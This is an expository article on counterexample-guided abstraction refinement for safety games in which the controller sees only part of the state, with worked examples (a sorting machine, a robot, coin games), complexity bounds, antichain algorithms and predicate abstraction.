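# Abstraction refinement for safety games with imperfect information

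## Safety games in which the controller sees only part of the state

A safety game is a mathematical model of a controller that must keep a system out of error states forever. Its two players are the controller and the environment, which stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as the items that arrive on a conveyor belt or the messages that other programs send. The controller wins a play if the play never reaches an error state. Computer scientists use these games for synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it must do, because a strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment is a correct controller.

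In the simplest safety games the controller sees the complete state, but real controllers rarely do. They read sensors of finite precision, and a process in a distributed program cannot read the private variables of other processes. Games in which the controller sees only part of the state are called games with imperfect information (or incomplete information, or partial observation). Models of software and physical plants also tend to have enormous or infinite state spaces, which no algorithm can search state by state. Abstraction refinement instead solves a small approximation of the game and makes it more exact only where the result depends on it. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner (2008) proposed the first counterexample-guided abstraction refinement method for games with imperfect information in *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information*. The fullest account is Dimitrova's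 doctoral thesis, *Synthesis and Control of Infinite-State Systems with Partial Observability* (2013).

### Moves, plays and winning

Each state of the game is either a controller state or an environment state, and a play starts in one of the initial states. In a controller state, the controller picks an available action, and the play moves to an environment state. In an environment state, the environment picks the next state from those the rules allow. This may be another environment state, so several things can happen in the plant between two controller actions. The environment is not assumed to have any purpose, but the controller's strategy has to cope with every choice the environment could make.

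If the game is finite and the controller sees the full state, an algorithm can solve the game by working backwards. It first marks the error states and any state in which the player to move has no move left. It then marks every environment state that has a move into a marked state, and every controller state in which each available action leads to a marked state. It repeats this second step until no new marks appear. The controller wins from exactly the unmarked states, by taking any action that leads to another unmarked state. This strategy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

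### Observations and histories that look alike

To handle imperfect information, the model also needs a relation between states that look the same to the controller. In practice, this relation comes from the variables that describe a state. The controller sets the output variables and can read the input variables, which the environment sets. The remaining variables are hidden from the controller. Two states look the same if they agree on every variable the controller can see, including the one that records whose turn it is.

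Dimitrova places three requirements on this relation. States that look alike must belong to the same player. When two of the controller's actions in a state have different results, the controller must be able to tell those results apart. The same actions must be available in any two controller states that look alike, since otherwise the available actions would leak information about the hidden variables.

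The relation extends from states to histories. Two histories s₀s₁…sₙ and s′₀s′₁…s′ₙ look alike if they have the same length and sᵢ looks like s′ᵢ at every position i. A strategy f maps each history that ends in a controller state to an action, and f is observation-based if f(h) = f(h′) whenever h and h′ look alike. A controller can implement only observation-based strategies. The controller wins the game if it has an observation-based strategy under which no play from any initial state reaches an error.

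Under this definition, the controller makes an observation at every step, even when the environment moves. Dimitrova's refinement method uses the same convention. Under other conventions, the controller might observe only the states in which it is its turn to move, or only changes in what it observes. An error counts even if the controller does not notice it. If an algorithm needs errors to be visible, a translation can make them visible in safety games, with only linear overhead when the game is finite.

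A toy robot example in the same thesis shows that hiding a single variable can make a game unwinnable. The robot starts at x = 0 in the left half of a room, with y somewhere between 0 and 1, and must be in the right half after at most four moves. A move east adds 2 to x, and a move north or south changes y by 1. A wall at x = 5 has a passage that the robot can get through only if y lies strictly between 0 and 2. From y = 0, the robot has to step north once before it reaches the wall, and it needs its other three moves to go east. From y = 1, that same step would take it to y = 2 and into the wall, so it must go straight east. A controller that sees y can win from every starting point, but one that sees only x can't, because no single plan works for both y = 0 and y = 1.

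Suppose the environment's first move fixes y. Then every plan fails for some value of y, but no single value defeats every plan, so neither player has a winning strategy. With perfect information, one of the two players always has a winning strategy in a safety game with a single initial state and a single result for each action. So under imperfect information, showing that no environment strategy beats every controller does not prove that a winning controller exists.

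### Sensors with errors

This model can represent a noisy sensor without probabilities. The designer specifies which readings the sensor can give for each true value, and the environment picks one of them. For example, if a scale may be off by one unit, the environment can show 3, 4 or 5 for a true weight of 4, and a controller that reads 4 must allow for true weights of 3, 4 and 5.

When observations overlap, one state can allow several observations and one observation can fit several states, so observations no longer partition the states. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, restore the partition by making the observation part of the state. Each state of the new game is a pair (ℓ, o), where ℓ is a state of the old game and o is an observation that ℓ allows. The new game has a move from (ℓ, o) to (ℓ′, o′) whenever the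 old game has a move from ℓ to ℓ′ under the same action, and two pairs look alike if they share the same o. A player has a winning strategy in the new game if and only if that player has one in the old game.

In this model, the environment can repeat the same sensor error at every reading, so weighing an item ten times and taking the average guarantees no more than weighing it once. An engineer who knew the errors were independent could do better. However, a winning strategy works for every pattern of errors within the stated range, including patterns with a common cause, such as a scale that has lost its calibration. It guarantees nothing if an error falls outside that range, even if this happens only once in a million readings.

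### A sorting machine with two imperfect sensors

Dimitrova's thesis contains a small production system in which the controller must combine two incomplete reports. Each round runs as follows, with weights restricted to whole numbers.

1. The environment produces an item. Items of type 0 weigh from 1 to 5, items of type 1 from 4 to 10. The controller sees neither the type nor the weight.
2. A first sensor reports the size. It gives size 1 for items of type 0 that weigh at most 2 and for items of type 1 that weigh at most 7. All other items have size 2.
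3. The size report disappears, and a second sensor gives the weight as low (below 3), middle (3 to 5) or high (6 or more).
4. The controller chooses box 0 or box 1. If the box matches the type, the next round begins. If it does not, the play enters an error state and stays there.

In the thesis, the second sensor displays any number the environment chooses from the band containing the true weight. An item of weight 4 can show up as 3 or 5.9. Because the bands do not overlap, the controller learns only the band from this number, so the words low, middle and high carry the same information.

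Neither sensor is enough alone. Size 1 covers light items of type 0 and a good many of type 1; size 2 is just as mixed. A middle reading can come from an item of type 0 that weighs 3, 4 or 5, or from one of type 1 that weighs 4 or 5. Even a perfect scale would leave the last two weights undecided, because both types occur at 4 and at 5. Taken together, however, the two reports always settle the matter:

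| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| After size 1 | type 0 (weight 1 or 2) | type 1 (weight 4 or 5) | type 1 (weight 6 or 7) |
| After size 2 | cannot occur | type 0 (weight 3, 4 or 5) | type 1 (weight 8, 9 or 10) |

The controller can win because no cell contains both types, but it needs memory. When it chooses a box, it no longer sees the size report. It observes "middle" after both size 1 and size 2, although size 1 requires box 1 and size 2 requires box 0. A strategy that uses only the current observation must choose the same box in both cases, so the environment can defeat it with a single item of the type that needs the other box. One bit of memory is enough. The controller stores the size when it appears, uses it to choose the box, and can then forget it. An observation-based strategy may treat the two histories differently because they differ in an earlier observation.

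The convention about when the controller observes also matters here. The size report appears and vanishes while the environment is moving, so a controller that observed only the states in which it moves would never see the report and would lose.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues note that memoryless strategies suffice for safety games with perfect information, but that even simple safety objectives can require memory when information is imperfect. A strategy with memory is usually a finite machine that reads observations, updates an internal state and outputs actions. In general, the internal state has to record the set of states the system may be in.

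### Why tossing a coin does not help

Random choice is a well-known remedy for missing information in games, but it cannot replace the memory in the sorting machine. If the controller tosses a coin at every middle reading, then whatever the coin's bias, one of the two types goes into the wrong box with probability at least one half. If the environment keeps sending items of that type with a middle reading, the probability of no errors after ten items is at most 1 in 1,024, and it tends to zero as the play continues.

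Whenever a randomised observation-based strategy excludes errors with certainty, a deterministic one does too. For each class of histories that look alike to the controller, the deterministic strategy always plays one fixed action, chosen from those the randomised strategy plays with positive probability. It is still observation-based, and every play it allows was already possible under the randomised strategy, so none reaches an error. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues give this argument for any objective that a strategy must achieve with certainty.

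Requiring safety only with probability 1 makes no difference either. If a randomised strategy allows a path to an error, that path has finitely many steps. The environment can play its moves along the path, and the controller's random choices then follow it with positive probability, so the probability of staying safe is below 1.

Reachability objectives are different, because randomizing can help the controller. In one of the same paper's examples, the environment secretly moves to one of two states that look alike, and the controller has to guess which. A right guess leads to the goal, and a wrong one allows another attempt. Every deterministic strategy loses, because some sequence of secret moves makes all its guesses wrong. A controller that guesses by flipping a fair coin reaches the goal with probability 1, since it has an even chance on every attempt. A wrong guess in this example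 only delays the controller, whereas in a safety game a single wrong guess can lose the play for good.

### Refining an approximate game when the controller sees everything

Methods for large games with imperfect information build on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an older technique for games with perfect information. CEGAR comes from model checking, the automatic verification of finished systems. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, start from a coarse model of a program and use the erroneous, or "spurious", counterexamples it produces to improve it. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003), in *Counterexample-guided Control*, extend this method to games, where a counterexample has to be a strategy of the environment that answers each action the controller might try, rather than the single faulty run that can suffice in verification.

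The method groups the original states into a small number of abstract states. In *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2005), the controller may move from abstract state A to abstract state B only if every original state in A has a move into B, whereas the environment may do so if at least one original state in A has such a move. The controller thus has fewer options than in the original game and the environment has more, so a controller that wins the abstract game also wins the original.

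If the controller loses the abstract game, it may still win the original one, because the abstraction favors the environment. The algorithm therefore checks whether the environment's winning strategy also works in the original game. If it does, no controller exists. If it does not, the strategy fails at some abstract state that groups original states with different possibilities. The algorithm splits this state and solves the abstract game again.

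In a version of the sorting machine where the controller sees every variable, let one abstract state stand for all items that await a box. The environment wins this abstract game because box 0 is wrong for some items and box 1 is wrong for others. No single item makes both boxes wrong, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the abstract state by type removes the counterexample, and the controller then wins by reading the type. The controller of the real machine cannot use this strategy because neither sensor reports the type.

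## Tracking what the controller knows, and what it costs

A controller that cannot observe the full state can still work out which states the game may currently be in from the rules, its own past actions and its observations. These possible states form its knowledge set. In 1984, John Reif showed how to turn a game with imperfect information into one with perfect information by using knowledge sets as the states. The controller wins the new game exactly when it has an observation-based winning strategy in the original, but the new game can be exponentially larger.

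### The subset construction

This translation is called the subset construction. Dimitrova gives a version for safety games in which the controller observes something at every step but may fail to notice an error.

1. Group the initial states by what the controller observes in them. Each group is an initial knowledge set.
2. Take a knowledge set s. If the controller is to move, pick an action a and collect every state that a can lead to from some state in s. Call the result Post_a(s). If the environment is to move, collect every state it can choose from some state in s.
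3. Split the result by observation. If γ(o) is the set of states in which the controller observes o, then each nonempty set Post_a(s) ∩ γ(o) is a possible next knowledge set.
4. Mark a knowledge set as losing if it contains an error state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new knowledge set and every available action until no new sets appear.

In the new game, the controller chooses actions and the environment chooses among possible observations. A knowledge set is losing if it contains even one error state, because the controller has to rule out errors completely.

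Observations shrink the knowledge set, and hidden moves of the environment enlarge it. *Games with Imperfect Information*, by Doyen and Raskin, illustrates both effects with a game of three coins. At the start two coins show heads (H) and one shows tails (T), and the controller learns only the number of heads. In each round the controller names a coin, which the environment must turn over. The controller wants three heads and must never let all three coins show tails.

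The controller's first knowledge set is {HHT, HTH, THH}. If it names coin 1 and does not win at once, the set becomes {THT, TTH}. Naming coin 1 again gives {HHT, HTH}. Naming coin 2 then either wins or leaves only HTT, from which the controller can win in two more moves. If the environment may also swap the two coins that the controller did not name, the coins may show HTT or TTH after the move on coin 2, so the set still has two members. In this version the controller has no deterministic winning strategy, because the environment can undo what the controller learns.

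### Five knowledge sets in the sorting machine

The sorting machine has twelve possible items, five of type 0 and seven of type 1. Write (0, 3) for an item of type 0 that weighs 3. When an item arrives, the knowledge set contains all twelve. The size report splits it into two sets of six, and the weight reading splits these again, so that the controller has one of five knowledge sets when it chooses a box:

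- size 1, low: {(0, 1), (0, 2)}
- size 1, middle: {(1, 4), (1, 5)}
- size 1, high: {(1, 6), (1, 7)}
- size 2, middle: {(0, 3), (0, 4), (0, 5)}
- size 2, high: {(1, 8), (1, 9), (1, 10)}

The size report is gone by then, but the knowledge set still reflects it. In each of the five sets above, all items have the same type, so one box is right for every item in that set. If the controller chooses that box, the machine returns to its starting state, and the controller begins the next round with the same knowledge it had at the start of the last.

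Only ten knowledge sets can occur in this game. One contains the waiting machine, one the newly arrived items, two follow the size report, five follow the weight reading, and the last contains the error state. With so few sets, the backward marking procedure for games with perfect information quickly finds the winning strategy in the new game.

### Why the two games have the same winner

The proof relies on the fact that a state belongs to the current knowledge set if and only if some real history ends in that state and produces exactly the actions and observations so far. This follows by induction, because each step collects all successors of the possible states and discards only those that conflict with the new observation.

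Suppose first that the controller has a winning strategy in the game of knowledge sets. In the original game, it can update its knowledge set after every observation and play the action that this strategy prescribes. The resulting strategy is observation-based, since histories that look the same to the controller produce the same knowledge sets. It is also safe, because the real state always belongs to the knowledge set, and no knowledge set reached under the winning strategy contains an error state.

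For the other direction, suppose that the controller has an observation-based winning strategy f in the original game. Every finite play in the game of knowledge sets comes from at least one real history. All such histories look the same to the controller, so f prescribes the same action after each of them, and the controller can play that action in the new game. If this play reached a knowledge set containing an error state, some real history that follows f would end in that state, and f would not be winning.

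For safety, a finite history is enough to show that a strategy fails. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the equivalence to objectives that depend on what happens infinitely often. For these, they must assemble an infinite real play from finite pieces, using König's lemma, which says that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node has an infinite path. Their objectives must also be visible to the controller, which safety games do not require.

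If the controller can win the game of knowledge, it can do so with a memoryless strategy. By the equivalence, it can then win the original game by remembering only its current knowledge set. If the original game is finite, the controller can therefore be a finite machine.

The model lets the environment see the complete state, but this makes no difference when the controller's strategy is deterministic. Such a strategy has to withstand every possible sequence of environment moves, and an environment that saw nothing could produce a harmful sequence by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an environment that remembers only the current state and the number of turns played can still defeat any controller strategy that is not winning.

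The new game is also determined, whereas in the original game sometimes neither player has a winning strategy, as in the robot example. In the game of knowledge sets, the environment does not have to choose a starting value of y, because the initial set contains all possible values. Whatever the controller plans, the set eventually contains a state in which the robot has failed. Dimitrova proves that every safety game of this kind has either an observation-based winning strategy or a counterexample tree whose nodes are labelled with knowledge sets, but never both. If the controller has only finitely many actions and such a tree exists, then a finite one does too.

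### When a knowledge set is not enough

Knowledge sets record which states are possible, but not how likely they are or what the controller has already tried. They are enough for guaranteeing safety with certainty, which depends only on which states are possible. The missing information can matter in games with chance moves and other objectives. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) shows this for a controller that cannot randomize its actions and must reach a goal with probability 1 or with positive probability.

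In one example, the controller cannot distinguish two hidden states. In the first, action a reaches the goal with probability one half and otherwise changes nothing. In the second, action b does the same. The wrong action never has any effect, so failed attempts rule out neither state and the knowledge set never changes. A deterministic strategy that depends only on this set repeats the same action forever and fails in one of the two states. A strategy that alternates between a and b reaches the goal with probability 1, but it needs memory of the last action tried. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that exponential memory is still enough when the controller has partial observation and the environment has full observation.

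### How quickly the sets multiply

A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states, and each could in principle be a knowledge set. Models of programs and machines usually describe states by variables, and the number of possible knowledge sets grows even faster with the number of variables. If only k Boolean variables are hidden, each observation is compatible with up to 2ᵏ states.

| Hidden Boolean variables | States that look alike | Possible knowledge sets among them |
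|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

These are upper limits. All states in a knowledge set have the same observation, and the rules of the game may exclude most of the remaining sets. The twelve items of the sorting machine have 4,095 nonempty subsets, but only 65 lie within a single weight band, and only five can occur when the controller chooses a box. An algorithm that builds the game forward from the initial set creates only the sets that can occur, though how much this saves depends on the game.

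### Why the exponential cost is unavoidable in general

Doyen and Raskin explain that a finite safety game with perfect information can be solved in time proportional to its size. The same procedure takes time exponential in the size of the original game when applied to the game of knowledge sets. The problem is therefore in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2 raised to a polynomial in the input size.

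Reif also proved a lower bound, and Chatterjee and colleagues give the details for games in which the controller must reach a goal. The proof uses alternating Turing machines. In some control states, such a machine accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, while in others every possible next step must lead to acceptance. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input on a tape of polynomial length is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME.

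The proof translates the machine into a game. The controller picks the next step in control states of the first kind, the environment picks it in those of the second kind, and the controller wins if the machine accepts. A tape with three symbols and 100 cells has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible contents, too many to store in the states of a small game. Instead, the controller must announce the symbol under the machine's head and the symbol in the cell to which the head moves next.

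To check the symbols the controller announces, the environment secretly chooses one cell to monitor at the start. The hidden part of the state stores only that cell's position and current symbol. With 100 cells and three possible symbols, this gives 300 combinations. The controller loses if it announces a wrong symbol for the monitored cell. Since it does not know which cell is monitored, any wrong symbol could make it lose, so it must simulate the machine faithfully to guarantee a win. A winning strategy therefore exists if and only if the machine accepts.

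The game has few states but exponentially many knowledge sets. While the controller plays honestly, its knowledge set contains one possibility for each cell that the environment may be monitoring, together with the symbol in that cell. The set therefore encodes the whole tape, and each of the exponentially many possible tape contents gives a different set.

### The same bound for safety

The controller in that proof has to reach a goal, whereas in a safety game it only has to avoid errors. *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) shows that safety games are just as hard, by translating any parity game with imperfect information into a safety game that is only polynomially larger. Parity games are a general class that includes reachability games. Every observation in a parity game has a number, called its priority, and the controller wins a play if the smallest priority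 that appears infinitely often is even.

The translation uses a bound on how often a play under a winning strategy can visit an odd priority without visiting a smaller one. The game of knowledge sets has fewer than 2ⁿ states, and a memoryless strategy is enough to win it. If a play under a winning memoryless strategy visited the same odd priority more than 2ⁿ times without visiting a smaller one, it would pass through some knowledge set twice. The environment could then repeat the moves in between forever and win. The translation therefore only needs to count these visits and treat an overflow as an error. This turns the parity condition into a safety condition, but an ordinary counter up to 2ⁿ would need exponentially many states.

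Berwanger and Doyen build a much smaller counter out of hidden loops. Each loop has a different prime number of states, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The environment secretly puts a token in one loop, and the token advances by one state each time the counter increases. At every increase, the controller must name a loop, and it makes an error if the token is in that loop and is just completing a cycle. Since the controller cannot see the token, it must name a loop in which no token would be completing a cycle at that moment.

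With loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the controller can always find a safe answer for the first 29 increases. At the thirtieth, all three loops would complete a cycle together, and every answer could be wrong. This counter has 10 states and counts to 29, while one built from the first ten primes has 129 states and counts to 6,469,693,229. In the full construction, the environment also secretly chooses which odd priority the counter follows, so the controller has to keep the count for every odd priority within bounds.

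Together with the upper bound, this makes safety games with imperfect information EXPTIME-complete. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm solves all these games in polynomial time. Unlike hardness results for NP, this conclusion does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

How much hidden information adds to the complexity of synthesis depends on how the designer states the problem. Synthesis from a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes how a system may behave over time, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case whether or not the controller sees everything. A short formula can describe a very large game, so hidden information does not raise the complexity class. Chatterjee and colleagues object to the conclusion that imperfect information adds no difficulty. When the input is an explicit game graph, solving the game takes polynomial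 time with perfect information but exponential time in the worst case with imperfect information.

### Infinitely many states

Dimitrova proves the equivalence for infinite games too, but there the proof no longer provides an algorithm. A knowledge set may have infinitely many members, and infinitely many different knowledge sets may occur. Suppose a hidden counter starts at 0 and the environment may increase it by 1 at each step without the controller noticing. The knowledge sets are then {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, and step 5 of the construction never ends.

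Formulas can help with the first problem. If the items in the sorting machine could have any real weight, the formula "type 1 and weight from 4 to 5" would describe an infinite knowledge set in a few symbols, and for many kinds of formula a program can compute the successors of such a set. But the sequence of formulas may still never end, and safety games over infinite state spaces are undecidable in general. For this reason, Dimitrova uses the subset construction on infinite games only to prove that other methods are correct.

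### Storing only the largest winning sets

For finite games, we can often avoid listing all the winning knowledge sets. If the controller can win with knowledge set s, it can also win with any nonempty subset of s by playing the same strategy, which then has fewer possibilities to handle. It is therefore enough to store the maximal winning sets, those that no other winning set contains. These form an antichain, a collection in which no set contains another.

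*A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, 2006) presents an algorithm based on this idea. It works backwards from the safety requirement without constructing the game of knowledge sets. Chatterjee and colleagues extended the algorithm from safety objectives to all objectives that a finite automaton on infinite sequences can define, including parity objectives.

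Its central operation is the controllable predecessor, written CPre. Given a collection q of knowledge sets, CPre(q) contains the sets from which the controller can force the next knowledge set into q:

CPre(q) = { s | there is an action a such that, for every observation o, Post_a(s) ∩ γ(o) is empty or belongs to q }

Let W₀ contain all nonempty sets without an error state. The algorithm then computes

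Wᵢ₊₁ = W₀ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ)

until two successive collections are equal. From the sets in Wᵢ, the controller can avoid errors for at least i more steps. Each collection contains the next one, so in a finite game the sequence must stop. It stops at the greatest fixed point, the largest collection W with W = W₀ ∩ CPre(W), and this contains exactly the winning sets. The controller wins the game if all its initial knowledge sets belong to W.

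The antichain version stores only the maximal members of each collection. It checks whether Post_a(s) ∩ γ(o) is a subset of some stored set, rather than a member of q. After each step, it deletes every set contained in another.

### The calculation on the sorting machine

When the controller chooses a box, all 4,095 nonempty sets of items belong to W₀, because no error has happened yet. The next collection, W₁, keeps only the sets for which one box is right for every item. These are the 2⁵ − 1 = 31 sets with only type 0 items and the 2⁷ − 1 = 127 sets with only type 1 items, so 158 sets are winning. They are the nonempty subsets of two maximal sets, one with all five items of type 0 and the other with all seven items of type 1.

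One step earlier, the controller has seen the size report but not the weight reading. Here a set of items is winning if each possible reading leaves only one type. Every item that weighs less than 3 is of type 0 and every item that weighs 6 or more is of type 1, so only a middle reading can leave both types. The algorithm finds two maximal sets in W₂. One contains all items of type 1 and the two lightest of type 0, nine items in total. The other contains all items of type 0 and the items of type 1 that weigh at least 6, ten in total. The winning sets are the 1,407 nonempty subsets of these two sets.

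Before the size report, all twelve items are possible. After it, the possible items are either the six of size 1, which all lie in the nine-item set, or the six of size 2, which all lie in the ten-item set. The full set of twelve is therefore winning, the third step removes nothing, and the calculation ends.

This calculation includes many sets that never occur in play. For example, the controller never knows only that an item is of type 0, because the sensors always give it more information. A forward construction would create only the ten sets that can occur, and is adequate for this small machine. Antichains help when many knowledge sets can occur but a few large winning sets contain them.

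### The cost of a single step

Updating even a small antichain can take a lot of computation. Suppose the antichain has t sets and there are p observations. For a given action, there are tᵖ ways to assign one of the t sets to each observation. Each assignment gives a candidate, the largest set of states from which the successors consistent with each observation all lie in the set assigned to it. In the sorting machine, before the weight reading, two maximal sets and three readings give eight candidates, of which six lie inside the other two. With 10 sets and 20 observations, there would be 10²⁰ candidates for each action.

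In *Alpaga*, Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) present a solver for parity games with imperfect information that addresses this problem. They point out that a natural decision problem about the controllable predecessor is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely. Their program, Alpaga, represents the candidates with binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that store a Boolean function without listing all its values. To represent a collection of knowledge sets, it uses one Boolean variable per state. For a single knowledge set, it numbers the states in binary, so 1,000 states need only 10 variables. The program also includes a version that enumerates the possibilities directly.

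Alpaga returns the maximal winning sets and a strategy stored as triples of a knowledge set, a rank and an action. During play, the controller finds the triples whose set contains its current knowledge set and uses the action of the one with the lowest rank. Alpaga deletes a triple if another one has a larger set and a rank that is no higher. In the sorting machine, two triples are enough to choose the box. One chooses box 0 for every set of type 0 items, and the other chooses box 1 for every set of type 1 items.

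The published timing is for an example with three states, which is too small to show how the method scales. Alpaga took about 0.022 seconds, 0.013 of them to solve the game, and found that the controller could not win from the initial state. In a more substantial demonstration, Berwanger and colleagues used the program to design a protocol that prevents two processes from using a shared resource at the same time and ensures that neither waits forever. The strategy it found corresponds to Peterson's protocol, a classic solution to this problem. The method can therefore handle a real design question, although Peterson's protocol is only a few lines long.

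De Wulf and colleagues also apply their theory to some infinite systems. Their algorithm does not need to build the subset construction first, so it can work where that construction is not available. They show that a discrete control problem is decidable for rectangular automata, models in which continuous quantities change at rates within fixed intervals, such as a water level that rises by 1 to 2 centimetres a minute.

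### Games whose antichains remain exponential

Antichains do not improve the worst case, as the prime-number counters show. After a given number of increases, the controller knows where the token would be in each loop but not which loop holds it, so its knowledge set has one state from each loop. With the first ten primes there are 6,469,693,230 such sets, because every combination of positions occurs once before the counter repeats. All of them have ten members, so none contains another. Deleting subsets therefore does not reduce the number of sets stored unless a larger winning set covers several of them.

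In some games no such larger sets can help. Berwanger and Doyen point out that their counters lead to safety games in which every winning strategy needs exponentially large memory. An antichain for such a game must also be exponentially large, because a winning controller can use its maximal winning sets as memory. The controller stores a maximal set that contains its current knowledge set and plays an action that is safe from every state in that maximal set. After the next observation, some maximal set contains all the states that are then possible, and the controller stores that one instead.

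## Building an abstract game that never overstates the controller's knowledge

The subset construction works on individual states, so it needs more computation as the number of states that look alike grows, and it may never finish on an infinite game. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner group the original states first and then track what the controller knows about the groups. The result is a finite abstract game with perfect information, which the backward marking procedure can solve.

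### Why the grouping comes first

For a finite game, a program could instead build all the knowledge sets and then shrink the resulting game with the refinement method of Henzinger and colleagues for games with perfect information. But it would have to build the full game first. Twenty states that look alike to the controller have 1,048,575 nonempty subsets. If the program first sorts those states into two groups, only three possibilities remain: the state is in the first group, in the second, or may be in either. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner argue that the full subset construction is practically infeasible for realistic systems, so the program has to abstract the game before building knowledge sets.

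Grouping states makes the controller's knowledge less precise. A real controller may know that the game is in one of three particular states, while the abstract game records only the group that contains them. This is safe as long as every error disadvantages the controller. As with perfect information, the abstraction may add moves only for the environment and remove them only from the controller. It must also give the controller no more knowledge than it has in the real game.

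### Sets of truth values as abstract states

The groups come from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the variables, such as x < 6. A valuation a assigns true or false to each predicate in a finite set P, and γ(a) is the set of original states in which the predicates have these truth values. The program discards a valuation a if γ(a) is empty, as when a makes both x < 6 and x ≥ 9 true.

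A predicate is observable if it mentions only variables the controller can see, and hidden otherwise. Two valuations look alike if they agree on every observable predicate. An abstract state is a nonempty set of valuations that all look alike, so it is a knowledge set made of valuations instead of states. It represents every original state that lies in γ(a) for some valuation a in the set. P always includes a predicate for whose turn it is, so each abstract state belongs to one player.

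Dimitrova illustrates this with the robot game, in which the controller sees x but not y, the number of steps taken or the flag that records collisions. She uses eleven predicates. Seven are observable and concern the turn, the last direction chosen and the value of x. The four hidden ones are steps > 3, the collision flag, y ≥ 4 and y ≤ −4. The last two are errors because the robot would hit an outer wall.

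An abstract state is an error state if it represents at least one original error state. For example, one possible abstract state contains two valuations that differ only in whether y ≥ 4. In both, it is the controller's turn, the last move was north, x lies between −1 and 6, the robot has taken at most three steps without a collision, and y is above −4. The controller cannot rule out that y has reached 4, so this abstract state is an error state.

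To find the initial abstract states, the program collects every valuation that fits some original initial state and splits the collection by the observable predicates.

### Which moves the abstract game contains

The notation v → w means that the original game has a move from state v to state w. A valuation b can follow an abstract state A if v → w for some state v that A stands for and some w in γ(b). The program collects all valuations that can follow A and splits them by the observable predicates. Each part B is a candidate for the next abstract state.

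If a successor B of A contains a valuation, it also contains every valuation that looks the same to the controller and can follow A. Otherwise, the abstract game could have one successor in which a hidden predicate is true and another in which it is false, and the controller would learn the predicate's value by seeing which one came next.

The environment may move from A to B if a single original move supports the step:

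∃a ∈ A, ∃v ∈ γ(a), ∃b ∈ B, ∃w ∈ γ(b): v → w

The controller may move from A to B only if the step is possible from every original state that A stands for:

∀a ∈ A, ∀v ∈ γ(a), ∃b ∈ B, ∃w ∈ γ(b): v → w

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner call these may transitions and must transitions. A controller that knows only A has to choose a move that works in every case. An unreachable state can justify an environment move, because γ(a) includes all states with the right truth values, even those that no play reaches. This can make the abstract game harder for the controller than the original, but never easier.

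The program finds these moves without listing the original states. It writes the valuation a, the rule for the move and the valuation b as one logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any values of the variables satisfy it. Such solvers exist for linear arithmetic and many other theories, and one answer can cover infinitely many original states.

The predicates also determine which of the controller's actions are distinct in the abstract game. In a version of the robot game where the controller sees everything, Dimitrova starts with predicates only for the turn and the conditions that define an error. None of these involves the chosen direction, so north, south, east and west become one abstract move, and the environment moves as if it could pick the direction. After she adds predicates for north, east and south, the controller has four separate moves.

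### Predicates that mix visible and hidden variables

Suppose x is visible, h is a hidden whole number from 0 to 3, and P contains the predicate x + h > 5. If this predicate counted as observable, a controller that reads x = 4 would learn whether h is at least 2. No sensor provides this information, so the controller could not carry out a strategy that used it. A predicate that mentions any hidden variable must therefore count as hidden.

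This rule can discard knowledge that the real controller has. The controller knows that x + h > 5 is true when x = 6 and false when x = 2. Its truth value depends on h only when x is 3, 4 or 5. But if x + h > 5 is the only predicate about either variable, the abstract state keeps both truth values whatever the controller reads.

Observable predicates can restore the lost knowledge. If P also contains x > 5, the program discards the valuation in which x > 5 is true and x + h > 5 is false, because no original state satisfies it. A controller that sees x > 5 then knows that the mixed predicate is true. Adding x > 2 similarly determines its truth value for low readings. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner require that refinement avoid mixed predicates, because otherwise the abstract controller knows nothing about a condition on which the real controller has partial information.

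Separating visible from hidden variables is still not enough, because a controller can gather information over several steps. In an example from the same paper, a hidden variable h is 0 or 1, and the controller has to output its value. The controller also sees a number x that keeps its sign if h = 0 and changes it if h = 1. The controller cannot work out h from the current value of x alone, but it can by comparing two successive values.

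With the predicates h = 0 and x > 0, the abstract game can reproduce this reasoning. After a first positive reading, the abstract state contains one valuation for h = 0 and one for h = 1. A second positive reading leaves only h = 0, and a negative one leaves only h = 1. Without x > 0, both possibilities remain forever and the environment wins the abstract game. The predicate x > 0 is hard to guess from the last step alone, because the controller can win for any value of x.

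### When a new predicate removes moves

Adding predicates can hurt the controller, even though a larger set describes the original states more exactly. Dimitrova gives an example in which the controller sees all the variables. The current output is 0, the input is some positive number, and the controller can change the output to 1 or 2. With predicates for the turn, for each output value and for a positive input, the abstract game contains both moves.

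Adding the predicate "input = output" leaves the abstract controller with no moves, although the real controller can still choose either output. The predicate is observable, so all valuations in an abstract state must give it the same truth value. If the controller sets the output to 1, the predicate becomes true when the input is 1 and false for every other input. No abstract successor contains both results, so no single abstract successor is possible from every original state. Setting the output to 2 fails for the same reason.

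If a refinement loop allowed this, adding information could make the abstract game worse for the controller. Dimitrova prevents this by adding predicates that apply only in controller states. For each action and each combination of truth values of the observable predicates, the program computes the condition under which the action produces that combination. In the example, it replaces "output" in "input = output" with 1 and with 2 to get "input = 1" and "input = 2".

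These two predicates split the controller state into three, for input 1, input 2 and all other positive inputs. If the input is 1, setting the output to 1 always makes the input and output equal, and setting it to 2 always makes them different. Each move also has a certain result in the other two states, so the controller again has both moves in all three.

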